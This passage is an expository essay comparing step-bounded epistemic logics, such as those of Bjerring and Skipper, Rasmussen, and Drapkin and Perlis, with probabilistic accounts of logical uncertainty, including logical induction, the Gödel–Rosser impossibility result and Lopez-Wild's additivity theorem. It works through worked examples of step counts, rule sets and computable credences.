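# Step-bounded deductive logics and probabilistic accounts of logical uncertainty compared

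## What is logical omniscience, and why is it a problem for limited reasoners?

Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs. Two standard models of a rational agent assume it, namely epistemic logic, which deals with knowledge and belief, and probability theory, when probabilities represent degrees of confidence. No person or computer meets this ideal, because working out consequences takes time and memory, and there are infinitely many of them. Even a careful reasoner can accept all the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from them.

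Philosophers and logicians have worried about this mismatch since at least 1950 and have tried to fix it in two ways. Some count the steps of reasoning an agent can take. Others let the agent hold degrees of belief about matters it has not worked out. Explaining both approaches requires a few terms from the study of proof.

### The vocabulary of proof

An inference rule allows one sentence to be derived from certain others. The best known, modus ponens, derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". In an example from *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen 2015), someone who knows that it is snowing, and that it is cold outside whenever it snows, needs a single application of modus ponens to conclude that it is cold outside.

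A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is either an axiom (a sentence taken as a starting point) or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. If the two facts about snow are axioms, the argument above is a three-line proof that applies a rule once. If we add the axiom "if it is cold outside, the pond freezes", proving that the pond freezes takes two rule applications. The number of rule applications roughly measures how much work it takes to reach a conclusion.

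A theory consists of a set of axioms and its theorems, which are the sentences one can prove from those axioms. For example, 1+1=2 is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation. A theory leaves a sentence undecided when one can neither prove nor refute it from the axioms, however long one tries. For example, if we add a new symbol b, meaning "the coin landed heads", to the language of arithmetic but add no axioms about it, Peano arithmetic leaves b undecided.

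The axioms settle the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", since calculating the digit amounts to proving or refuting it. A reasoner who has not done the calculation still does not know whether the sentence is true. Logical omniscience rules out this kind of ignorance about sentences that the axioms settle.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of modern epistemic logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In his account, an agent knows a sentence when it is true in every possible world that the agent's information does not rule out. A possible world is a complete and consistent way that things could be.

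The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who can hear the yard outside but cannot see it. There are four possible worlds, depending on whether the yard has a hen and whether it has a dog. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so she knows there is one, but only one of them has a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

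A sentence B follows from a sentence A when B is true in every possible world in which A is true. "There is a hen or a dog" follows from "there is a hen", which is true in all the worlds that Zoe leaves open. So "there is a hen or a dog" is also true in all those worlds, and Zoe knows it. The same reasoning applies to every consequence of what she knows, however hard it is to see that it follows. If she knows the axioms of arithmetic, and Goldbach's conjecture follows from them, then she knows Goldbach's conjecture. She also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all possible worlds. Jago (2007) points out in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that this is so regardless of the length of the logical truth or the agent's memory or time for reasoning. The same argument applies to belief.

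Hintikka called it inadmissible to infer that someone knows q merely because he knows p and p entails q, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He first tried to solve the problem by changing the terminology, calling the denial of q "indefensible" given what the agent knows, whether or not she has noticed the entailment. Critics replied that this word blames a proposition when the shortfall lies in the agent's cognitive capacities.

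The model can be read more charitably as describing implicit knowledge, a notion that Rasmussen credits to Hector Levesque. An agent implicitly knows everything that follows from what it explicitly knows, so omniscience about implicit knowledge is true by definition and harmless. It is even useful for describing the information stored in an agent. But explicit knowledge is what an agent can act on and answer questions about, so a model in which Zoe explicitly knows Goldbach's conjecture makes false predictions about what she will say and do.

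### Credences and the digit of pi

Probability theory looks at first like a way out, because it allows for shades of confidence. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and somebody unsure of Goldbach's conjecture could presumably hold a credence of, say, 0.9 in it. The laws of probability forbid this. Credences are coherent when they obey those laws, and Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace omniscience to two of the consequences. A coherent agent has credence 1 in every logical truth, and its credence never drops from a sentence to something that the sentence implies. The second holds because, if A implies B, the cases in which B is true divide into those in which A is true as well and those in which it is not:

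Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) ≥ Pr(A).

For simple sentences, it is good advice to be at least as confident in what a sentence implies as in the sentence itself. For example, someone who is 80% confident that it is raining should be at least 80% confident that it is raining or snowing.

The problem arises with sentences whose logical connections are hard to see. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then it is provable in arithmetic, and so is "if 1+1=2, then φ". By the inequality above, Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ), so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and an agent certain that 1+1=2 must have credence 0 in φ. Either way, the agent cannot have a credence of about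 one in ten, which most people would find natural for a digit they have not looked up.

The implication from 1+1=2 to φ is a theorem of arithmetic, not of pure logic, so strictly the argument applies only to agents who take arithmetic for granted. This restriction does not help much, because anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 only because arithmetic proves it has the same reason to be certain about the digit, though they have not examined that reason.

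Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, takes up a practical complaint by the statistician Leonard Savage about the theory of personal probability. A person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking.

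A puzzle from Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* shows that an agent cannot represent uncertainty about a digit just by giving it a sensible probability and keeping the other laws of probability. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to the claim that the googolth digit of pi (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) is odd, and 0.5 to the claim that it is even. One of these claims is false and contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, so together with those axioms it implies every sentence, including "I will win a billion dollars". The laws require the agent to be at least as confident in a sentence's consequences as in the sentence itself. The agent must therefore be at least 50% confident of winning the billion, and should pay up to 500 million dollars for the bet. To avoid this, the agent must loosen the law about consequences, but it is hard to say how far.

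### Lacking information and lacking computation

Probability theory handles ignorance of a coin toss much more easily than ignorance of a digit of pi. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference in *Logical Induction* with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone may know exactly which program the computer runs and still be unsure of its output. If the input depended on a coin toss she did not see, thinking will not help. She must look at the coin, and can then update by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences on new evidence. If instead the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and she has not had time to work it out, she can reduce her uncertainty by calculating, without any new observation.

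Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a sentence when logic or computation already determines its truth value but the reasoner has not worked it out. Most practical reasoning mixes it with ordinary uncertainty about the world. Even a textbook use of Bayes' theorem involves some logical uncertainty, because it requires the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and finding that probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

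Agents can fail to be logically omniscient for reasons other than limited computation. Rasmussen mentions a chess computer that lacks one of the rules of chess and so may fail to decide whether White has a winning strategy, even with unlimited computing power. An agent may also lack a concept needed to understand the question. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who had views on whether England could avoid war with France but no concept of a nuclear weapon. They find it odd to say that he was not ignorant about whether England could avoid a nuclear war with France, even though avoiding any war entails avoiding a nuclear one. More time for deduction would not have helped him. The models that follow mostly exclude such cases and assume an agent who understands the sentences and has the rules but runs short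 of time.

### Two demands on a repair

A model can easily avoid logical omniscience by letting the agent believe any set of sentences, with no required connection between them. But such an agent may be unable to reason at all. It might believe that it is snowing and that snow brings cold, yet have no way to conclude that it is cold. Most people can draw that conclusion, and so can a proof-generating program for simple logic.

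Hence there are two demands, which Rasmussen calls non-closure and non-ignorance. Under non-closure, an agent with limited resources need not know everything that follows from its knowledge by any given rule, however simple. For example, somebody can know A and know B without knowing a long sentence that takes dozens of applications of the rule from A and B to "A and B" to build. Under non-ignorance, an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference and knows the rule can draw the conclusion, given sufficient resources. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper state the second demand more strictly: a logically competent agent does not miss the trivial consequences of its beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, can immediately answer "yes" when asked whether the streets are wet. This version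 is more useful because "sufficient resources" could include a thousand years of work.

The two demands are harder to reconcile than one might expect. If an agent believes every *easy* consequence of its beliefs, it ends up believing all of their consequences, even if we meant to let it miss the hard ones. Take a long proof whose every step is easy. The agent believes the premises, so it believes the first line that follows from them. That line is now one of its beliefs, so it believes the next line, and so on to the conclusion.

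Several well-known repairs fail to solve this problem. Hintikka later proposed adding impossible worlds, which may be incomplete or contradictory, to the worlds that an agent leaves open. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern required that an agent also be aware of a sentence in order to know it explicitly. Rasmussen argues that both proposals face the same choice. If the impossible worlds, or the sets of sentences of which the agent is aware, are unrestricted, the model guarantees no competence. If they must respect some rule, the agent is omniscient with respect to that rule. Rasmussen, like Bjerring and Skipper, thinks the trouble is that these models describe only what an agent knows at one moment and leave out the reasoning that takes it from one state of knowledge to the next. An agent can be able to infer that the streets are wet without already believing it.

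Both demands also apply to credences. An agent should be allowed to have less confidence in a remote consequence than in the axioms that imply it, but not to have 80% confidence in rain and 30% in rain or snow. Garrabrant and colleagues add that once a reasoner sees that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, its credences in the two outputs should sum to at most 1, even if it has not yet run the program.

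### Two families of repair

A step-bounded logic describes what an agent can come to know using a fixed set of inference rules and a step budget n, the largest number of rule applications the agent can make. Bjerring and Skipper build a logic of this type, and they trace the idea to work on step logic and active logic by Jennifer Drapkin, Donald Perlis and others from the 1980s onwards. The rules and the budget can differ from agent to agent, which seems right, since an inference that an experienced logician makes at a glance may be too hard for a first-year student. These logics identify which conclusions are within the agent's reach, but they supply no degree of confidence for those that are not, such as a remote digit of pi under a small budget.

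Probabilistic accounts of logical uncertainty assign credences to sentences that the agent has neither proved nor refuted, and revise them as the agent thinks for longer. Mathematicians do something similar informally. Garrabrant and colleagues report that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, mathematicians were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which his theorem does not prove. In logical induction, the most developed of these accounts, a reasoner receives batches of theorems from a slow deductive process and tries to give high credence to true sentences well before their proofs arrive. The reasoner succeeds if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its credences at limited risk. It can sensibly hold a credence near 0.1 that a particular late digit of pi is 7. However, the guarantees concern the long run, with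 poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their 2016 algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

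## What does a step-bounded logic say an agent can know?

In a step-bounded logic, what an agent can know depends on the set R of inference rules and the step budget n that the modeller gives her.

The system described here is a dynamic logic, which describes both what an agent believes and how reasoning can change it. Rasmussen, who later published as Skipper, gave axioms for such a logic in 2015. Bjerring and Skipper later gave a simpler version a semantics, an exact account of when its formulas are true. The 2015 version deals with knowledge and the later one with belief. The examples below use belief, but the difference matters little here. If the agent knows her premises, and R contains only sound rules, which never lead from true sentences to a false one, then whatever she derives is true.

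### n-entailment

The basic relation is n-entailment, a term introduced in Skipper and Bjerring's paper on credences. A set of sentences Γ n-entails a sentence A when one can infer A from Γ within n applications of the rules in R.

The relation is monotonic in n, which means that raising the step limit never removes a conclusion. If an agent can infer something in at most five steps, it can also infer it in at most six.

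Step-bounded consequence is not transitive. Suppose the rule set R contains only conjunction elimination, which derives either half of an "and" sentence from the whole. One application to "(A and B) and (A and B)" gives "A and B", and a second gives A. With a budget of one step, the long sentence therefore entails "A and B", and "A and B" entails A, but the long sentence does not entail A. Ordinary logical consequence is transitive, however long the proof. The two relations coincide only in the limit, when the step budget n grows without bound and R is complete, meaning that its rules suffice to derive every logical consequence.

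### The collapse argument

It is tempting to use n-entailment to define a competent but limited agent as one who believes everything that her beliefs n-entail, and nothing further. No such agent exists unless she is already omniscient with respect to her rules. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent believes every sentence in Γ.
2. She believes everything that her beliefs n-entail, where n is at least 1.
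3. A sentence q follows from Γ by some finite number of applications of the rules in R.

She therefore believes q, however long the derivation is. Each line follows by a single rule application from sentences she already believes, so by premise 2 she believes that line too, including the last line, q.

This argument does not depend on the length of the derivation or the size of n, so closing her beliefs under one step has the same result as closing them under a thousand.

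Premise 1 describes the case, and premise 3 describes ordinary deduction. Bjerring and Skipper argue that rules such as modus ponens are trivial to apply if anything is. Even if some other rules are hard, so that not every deduction is a chain of trivial steps, the agent would still be omniscient with respect to the easy rules. So premise 2 must be false, and any agent who is not omniscient must fail to believe something that is one step away from what she does believe.

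Mark Jago calls such failures epistemic oversights and finds them bizarre. In work from 2013 and 2014, he tried to soften the conclusion by comparing the situation to the paradox of the heap. Just as there is no exact grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap, he proposes, it is never determinate which trivial consequence an agent has missed, so we can never correctly accuse her of missing a particular one.

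Bjerring and Skipper answer with a simple artificial agent. It believes only p1, p1→p2, p2→p3 and so on up to some last conditional (the arrow abbreviates "if … then"), and it can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p2. Since the agent is not omniscient, it must be missing a trivial consequence, so it is missing p2, and there is nothing indeterminate about that. This seems right for an agent whose beliefs are a list in memory, but it may not settle the matter for people, whose beliefs nobody can list. Bjerring and Skipper's further point does apply to people. Someone may immediately answer "yes" to each of a hundred questions about trivial consequences of her beliefs, although she cannot have believed all hundred beforehand. Her ability to draw inferences explains this, and indeterminacy does not.

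### From closed beliefs to possible transitions

Bjerring and Skipper build that ability into the semantics. They treat each impossible world the agent leaves open as a list of sentences that need not obey any rule. The agent believes a sentence when every open world's list includes it.

The logic represents competence by how the lists can grow. An n-expansion of a list keeps every sentence on the original and adds only sentences that the original n-entails. For example, suppose a list contains just p→q and "not q". If R contains modus tollens, which derives "not p" from those two sentences, then adding "not p" gives a 1-expansion. If R also contains conjunction introduction, adding "not q and not q" gives a different 1-expansion. Adding nothing also counts, so every list is an expansion of itself. A possible world has no other expansion, since everything that follows from it is already true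 there.

Reasoning moves the agent from one belief state to another by replacing each open world with one of its n-expansions. Two operators describe these moves. Writing Bp for "the agent believes p":

- ⟨n⟩Bp means that the agent believes p after *some* n-step reasoning process.
- [n]Bp means that she believes p after *any* n-step reasoning process.

⟨n⟩Bp is true when every open world has an n-expansion that includes p, which in effect means that every open world n-entails p. The other operator adds little. Doing nothing is one of the available processes, so the agent believes p after every process only if she already believes it.

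Standard logics of belief include axiom K, by which anyone who believes p and p→q also believes q. Bjerring and Skipper instead prove a weaker principle, n-distribution. If p1, …, pk together n-entail q and the agent believes all of them, then ⟨n⟩Bq, meaning that she can come to believe q in n steps of reasoning. If R includes modus ponens, someone who believes p and p→q can come to believe q in one step, but she need not believe it yet. Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem extends this to premises that the agent must first work out. If she can reach p after one step and p→q after two, she can reach q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, the last of which is modus ponens.

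The collapse argument no longer works when n-distribution replaces premise 2. The first line of the derivation, q1, follows from Γ in one step, so ⟨1⟩Bq1 is true, but this means only that the agent is able to believe q1. Applying n-distribution to the second line within the same number of steps would require Bq1, which we do not have. Instead we get ⟨2⟩Bq2 for the second line, ⟨3⟩Bq3 for the third, and so on. The number grows with the length of the derivation, as it should, because n-entailment is not transitive.

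None of this refutes the collapse argument. Skipper and Bjerring say that a dynamic framework cannot avoid the result, and their agent violates premise 2, as every limited agent must. They drop only the assumption that a competent agent must already believe the easy consequences of her beliefs, and require instead that she be able to infer them.

The semantics makes ⟨n⟩Bp true in more cases than this gloss suggests. Suppose that R contains only modus ponens and that the agent leaves two worlds open. One lists exactly x and x→p, and the other lists exactly y and y→p. No sentence is on both lists, so she believes nothing. Yet p is one step away in each world, so ⟨1⟩Bp is true. She seems to have reasoned by cases over her open possibilities, which is not a rule in R. n-distribution guarantees that she can reach what her beliefs n-entail, but the converse fails, since ⟨n⟩Bp can be true of someone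 who could never derive p from her beliefs. The example in the next subsection avoids this complication by using a single open world.

Skipper and Bjerring credit Francesco Berto and Jago with a broader objection, that the operator ⟨n⟩ describes what an agent can infer, while a theory of rationality should describe what she ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if "ought" implies "can", a limit on her abilities also limits her obligations. They also doubt that agents have any general duty to draw inferences, since someone who drew every inference she could would fill her mind with trivia.

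The reply fits with what happens when we state the collapse argument in terms of duties. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, observes that many people think rationality requires us to accept whatever follows by one simple step, but a person who always met this requirement would be logically omniscient. He prefers a proposal of Gilbert Harman's, on which one must accept a simple consequence of what one knows only if one has, or ought to have, an interest in it. Someone who knows that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, should conclude that she is in danger. She has no such duty to accept the opening lines of a proof of Fermat's theorem. Harman's proposal stops the collapse for most long proofs, because nobody is interested in most of their intermediate lines, but it would not stop it for a mathematician who took an interest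 in every line.

### A chain of ten conditionals

Suppose an agent believes p0 and the ten conditionals p0→p1, p1→p2, …, p9→p10. R contains only modus ponens, the budget is 5, and she considers only one world possible, whose list consists of exactly these eleven sentences.

The agent derives p1 from p0 and p0→p1 in one step. Each further step yields one more letter, so p5 takes five steps and p6 takes six. Therefore ⟨5⟩Bp5 is true and ⟨5⟩Bp6 is false. Her beliefs entail p6 to p10, but she cannot derive them in five steps.

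Suppose she uses the whole budget. Her list now has sixteen sentences, the original eleven plus p1 to p5. A second round of five steps could then take her from p5 to p10. So ⟨5⟩⟨5⟩Bp10 is true, which means that after some five-step process, she can come to believe p10 through some further five-step process. She could also reach p10 in a single round of ten steps, so ⟨10⟩Bp10 is true as well.

The semantics doesn't settle whether an agent with a budget of 5 gets a second round of reasoning. Nothing in it uses up the budget, and a modeller may write ⟨5⟩ any number of times in a row. If R is complete and the rounds never stop, the agent can eventually reach any given consequence of its beliefs. So n limits a single round, and whoever applies the logic has to decide separately how many rounds the agent has time for.

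The agent's limit of five could also apply either to each conclusion or to everything she does in a round. The difference doesn't show with a single chain, but it matters if she has a second chain of the same length, from q0 to q10.

The step limit in the definition of an n-expansion applies to each conclusion separately. Every sentence the agent adds must be within n steps of the original list, but she can add any number of sentences. One five-step move can therefore add p1 to p5 and q1 to q5, which takes ten applications of modus ponens. With a thousand chains, one five-step move could contain five thousand applications. This fits poorly with Bjerring and Skipper's informal description, in which the move takes the agent to a state she can enter by performing up to n steps.

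Oddly, successive rounds of reasoning can reach a conclusion that a single round with the same total number of steps can't. If we add conjunction introduction to R, deriving "p5 and q5" takes five steps along each chain and one to join them, eleven in all, so ⟨6⟩B(p5 and q5) is false. But a round of five steps gives her both p5 and q5, since each takes only five steps to derive, and a further round of one step joins them, so ⟨5⟩⟨1⟩B(p5 and q5) is true.

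This could be fixed by requiring that a single derivation with at most n rule applications produce everything the agent adds. Holding both p5 and q5 would then take ten steps, and two rounds would never let the agent derive more than one round of their combined length. The theorem about adding up steps would still hold, since its bound already includes the steps for deriving each premise separately. The stricter definition seems clearly better for an agent meant to model a computer with a fixed limit on computation.

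### Variants with clocks and with costs

Drapkin and Perlis presented an early step logic, SL0, in *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*. They were concerned with agents for whom time passes while they think. A plan to rescue someone from an oncoming train is useless if it takes hours to work out. So each belief in SL0 has a time index, and the formula *i*α means that the agent has proved α by step *i* of its clock.

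At step *i*, the agent adds to its beliefs axioms of propositional logic that contain at most *i* connectives and use only the first *i* sentence letters. It also adds every sentence that follows by one application of modus ponens from sentences it proved earlier. It never loses a belief. Since the agent starts with no information about the world, everything it proves is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever the facts are.

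Drapkin and Perlis prove what they call analytic completeness: for every sentence α and every step *i*, their theory proves either that the agent has derived α by then or that it has not. This is possible because the agent has only finitely many beliefs at any step, and they can be listed. The theorem therefore covers what the agent *has* concluded, which is more definite than what it *could* conclude. But the agent has to be very rigid, drawing every available inference at every step and never choosing between them. More elaborate step logics let the agent reason about its own clock.

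A tick also differs from a rule application, because the clock measures the depth of a derivation, which is the length of the longest sequence of inferences in which each depends on the one before. If SL0's agent started with both chains of conditionals, it would have p5 and q5 after five ticks, and a thousand such chains would take no longer. Depth would be a fair measure for a machine with unlimited parallel processors, but a poor one for a person working with a pencil.

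Rasmussen's logic has neither feature. It has a separate operator for each rule, and each rule has its own cost, which can be thought of as the time the agent takes to apply it. In his example, Mary sees that it is raining and knows that if it is raining she should wear a rain jacket. She applies modus ponens, at cost μ, and concludes that she should wear one. Longer arguments are sequences of operators. For example, someone who knows "not not φ" and φ→ψ will know "φ and ψ" after applying double negation elimination (which removes the two "nots"), modus ponens and conjunction introduction, in that order. The total cost is the sum of the three rules' costs.

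The logic counts the total cost of an episode of reasoning. Rasmussen's Succession axiom allows one reasoning process to follow another, and their costs add. If modus ponens costs 1, holding both p5 and q5 costs 10. Rasmussen also assumes that the agent forgets nothing and that the facts stay fixed while she thinks, though he admits that both assumptions are implausible in many situations.

The table compares the three ways of counting on the two chains, assuming that each agent has modus ponens and conjunction introduction and that every rule costs 1.

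| | Reaching p5 | Holding both p5 and q5 | Reaching "p5 and q5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjerring and Skipper: smallest n for a single round | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Rasmussen: total cost | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Drapkin and Perlis: clock ticks | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Rasmussen gave axioms for his logic and left the semantics to future work, whereas Bjerring and Skipper gave a semantics without a proof theory. Solaki's thesis, *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (2017), combines the two. One of its frameworks treats reasoning steps as transitions between worlds and has a sound and complete logic. Another uses impossible worlds, and Solaki extends it to a quantitative system in which reasoning consumes resources. Because different rules can use different amounts, the system can distinguish agents whom a step count treats alike. For example, if modus ponens uses 1 unit and modus tollens uses 3, an agent with 5 units can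 apply modus ponens five times, or modus tollens once and modus ponens twice.

A budget that runs down as the agent spends it would also answer the question about second rounds. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) gives agents such a budget, but they reason perfectly and spend it on answers to questions. In its example, two countries with budgets of 15 and 10 want to learn a fact about the universe from a telescope. It would cost one of them 30 to build and the other 20, so neither can afford it alone. They build it at the lower price and pay 10 each, which leaves them with 5 and 0. The country with nothing left cannot buy another answer. In Bjerring and Skipper's logic, an agent with a budget of 5 still has 5 after every round.

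### How the rules change the length of a proof

Each of these counts depends on which rules the agent has. In an extreme case that Bjerring and Skipper give, the rule set R contains only modus tollens, and "not p" is the only trivial consequence of p→q and "not q", however large n is. They leave R open so that others can choose rules to suit the agent they want to model.

Even among sensible rules, the choice affects what the agent can know. In the chain of ten conditionals, p10 follows only from all eleven premises together. A rule with at most two premises can combine at most two lines at a time, so any set of such rules needs at least ten applications to derive p10. A three-premise rule that derives C from A, A→B and B→C takes the agent from p0 to p2, p4, p6, p8 and p10 in five steps. Adding this rule makes ⟨5⟩Bp10 true where it was false, although the agent's information and budget have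 not changed.

This rule may seem to undercount steps by packing two into one, and a logic like Rasmussen's can correct for that by counting each use as two steps. Other reductions in the number of steps are too large to correct this way.

Suppose an agent believes P(0) and also believes that for every number x, if P(x) then P(x+1). She wants to derive P(1024) using only modus ponens and instantiation, which derives a claim about a particular number from a claim about every number. She can obtain P(m+1) only by applying modus ponens to P(m) and the conditional "if P(m) then P(m+1)", and she can obtain that conditional only by instantiation. Each number after 0 therefore takes two steps, and P(1024) takes exactly 2,048.

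A second agent has the same beliefs and one extra rule. From "for every x, if P(x) then P(x+a)" and "for every x, if P(x) then P(x+b)", she may infer "for every x, if P(x) then P(x+a+b)". The rule is sound because P(x) implies P(x+a), which in turn implies P(x+a+b). Using her second belief as both premises, she learns that if P holds of a number, it also holds of the number two places on. Using that result as both premises extends the distance to four places, and ten applications of the rule extend it to 1,024. She then instantiates the final result at 0 and uses modus ponens to derive P(1,024), for a total of 12 steps.

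The same argument works for every power of 2. Reaching P(2ᵏ) takes the first agent 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps and the second k + 2. For k = 20, that is 2,097,152 steps against 22. The second agent's extra rule abbreviates about six textbook steps, but even if each use counts as six steps, she reaches P(1024) in 62. She is faster because she proves general lemmas and reuses them, while the first agent has no rule that lets her do this.

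"This agent can know A in n steps" is incomplete without the rule set R. An agent allowed 1,000 steps may be unable to reach a conclusion that another agent with the same information reaches within 12, even though both reason soundly. We can therefore rank agents by n alone only if they share the same rules. The dependence on R disappears only as n goes to infinity, where all complete sets of sound rules agree, but a limited reasoner has only finitely many steps.

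Applying the logic to a real reasoner therefore requires evidence about how that reasoner makes inferences. One can find a proof-generating program's rules in its code, but this evidence is much harder to get for people. Rasmussen leaves open to what extent people reason by applying inference rules.

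## Why can a limited reasoner not simply use ordinary probabilities?

Giving the reasoner more time would solve only part of the problem. With enough time, it could calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi and hold credence 1 or 0 in "the digit is a 7", as coherence requires. But no program can output coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic, however long it runs on each one.

### The impossibility proof

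Suppose such a program exists. Given any sentence of arithmetic, it eventually stops and outputs an exact fraction. These fractions obey the laws of probability, and each axiom of Peano arithmetic gets credence 1. We can use this program to build a second one that goes through all the sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... in a fixed order and, for each one, accepts either the sentence or its negation.

The second program joins everything it has accepted so far into one long "and" sentence, C, and it follows a single rule, which is to keep the credence of C above 0. For example, if Pr(φ1) = 0.3, it accepts φ1. If Pr(φ1 and φ2) = 0, it then accepts "not φ2", and C becomes "φ1 and not φ2", which still has credence 0.3. The program never gets stuck, because for any next sentence φ,

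Pr(C) = Pr(C and φ) + Pr(C and not φ).

If the left side is positive, at least one term on the right is positive too. When both are, the program accepts φ.

Let T be the set of all the sentences that the second program ever accepts. Then:

1. T is computable. To find out whether it contains φ50, run the first fifty rounds.
2. T is complete, because the program accepts every sentence or its negation.
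3. T is consistent. A proof of a contradiction from T would use only finitely many sentences, and C would include all of them by some round. C would then be contradictory and have credence 0, which the rule forbids.
4. T contains every axiom of Peano arithmetic. If φ is an axiom, "C and not φ" has credence 0, so the program accepts φ.

The Gödel–Rosser theorem rules out any such set. Kurt Gödel proved the first version in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. Because T is computable, arithmetic can express claims about proofs from T. Rosser's method gives a sentence R that states "in a list of all proofs, every proof of R from T comes after a proof of not-R". Suppose T is consistent. If T proved R, no earlier proof in the list would prove not-R. Arithmetic could verify this by checking the finitely many earlier proofs, so T would also prove not-R, a contradiction. If T proved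 not-R, arithmetic could verify in the same way that no earlier proof proves R. Any proof of R would then have to come later, which is what R states, so T would also prove R, again a contradiction. A consistent T therefore proves neither R nor not-R, so it is not complete.

Rosser's version matters here because Gödel's original theorem assumes a stronger condition than consistency, and T might not satisfy it. The first program can assign high probability to false sentences that arithmetic does not refute, and T may contain some of them.

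The proof still works if the program can only approximate each credence, to any accuracy we ask for. We could no longer test whether a credence is exactly 0, but we could approximate Pr(C and φ) and Pr(C and not φ) more and more closely until one of them was certainly positive, then accept φ or not φ accordingly. The search always ends, and it never accepts the negation of an axiom, because that negation has credence 0.

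A program that waits for a proof or a refutation before assigning a credence will never assign one to a sentence that arithmetic leaves undecided. If it stops waiting and outputs 0.5, the sentence may still have a proof that the program has not reached, and no program can always distinguish such sentences from undecided ones.

The principle of regularity forbids giving probability zero to any coherent hypothesis. Greco objects in *Humility and Complexity* (2025) that only ideally rational, logically omniscient agents can follow it. The objection seems right for arithmetic. An agent that gave zero to contradictions and a positive probability to everything else could test any sentence for consistency by checking whether its credence in it was zero, and no program can do that.

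### How close a program can get

A program can still get arbitrarily close to ordinary probabilities, in a weak sense. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses a construction due to Solomon Feferman, in which a program goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the sentences accepted so far refute it. The program cannot decide whether a refutation exists, but it can assume that there is none, keep searching, and revise its answer if it finds one. Its answer for any given sentence eventually stops changing. The resulting credences are all 0 or 1, but mixing several sets of accepted sentences can give values in between. If φ belongs to only one of two equally weighted sets, its credence is 0.5.

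Credences of this type are limit computable, meaning a program can output a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite beings because we can never tell how far the current guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. They don't object to all long-run guarantees. Statisticians rely on such guarantees constantly, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge.

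A natural extra requirement, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, rules out even limit-computable credences. Gaifman's condition requires the credence that some number has a property to equal the limit, as m grows, of the credences that at least one of the first m numbers has it. For example, calculation settles whether any of the first m even numbers is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the credence that there is a counterexample among them is 0 for every m, so the credence in the conjecture must be 1. Mercier and colleagues extend the argument to show that the credences must be 1 for every truth of arithmetic and 0 for every falsehood. A theorem of Alfred Tarski's then implies that no formula of arithmetic can define these credences, so they cannot be limit computable.

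### Lopez-Wild's result about additivity

A related theorem concerns the probabilities of events (sets of outcomes) rather than sentences. These probabilities are finitely additive if the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A and B exclude each other. They are countably additive if the same holds for infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Some philosophers, following Bruno de Finetti, require only finite additivity because it allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which every finite set of numbers has probability 0 and the set of all numbers has probability 1.

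Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that no computable reasoner can have such credences. His theorem is that no merely finitely additive probability measure on a countably generated algebra is computable. A measure is merely finitely additive if it is finitely but not countably additive, and an algebra is countably generated if all its events can be built from a countable list of basic ones. The abstract of the version published in 2026 omits "merely", but the theorem is false without it, because countably additive measures are also finitely additive and many of them are computable.

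The proof uses the fact that a machine must answer after reading a finite part of its input. Suppose it is computing the lottery and has read that a set contains 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m. If the set contains all numbers, the answer is 1, so for some m the machine must output something close to 1. But the set might contain only the numbers up to m, in which case the answer is 0.

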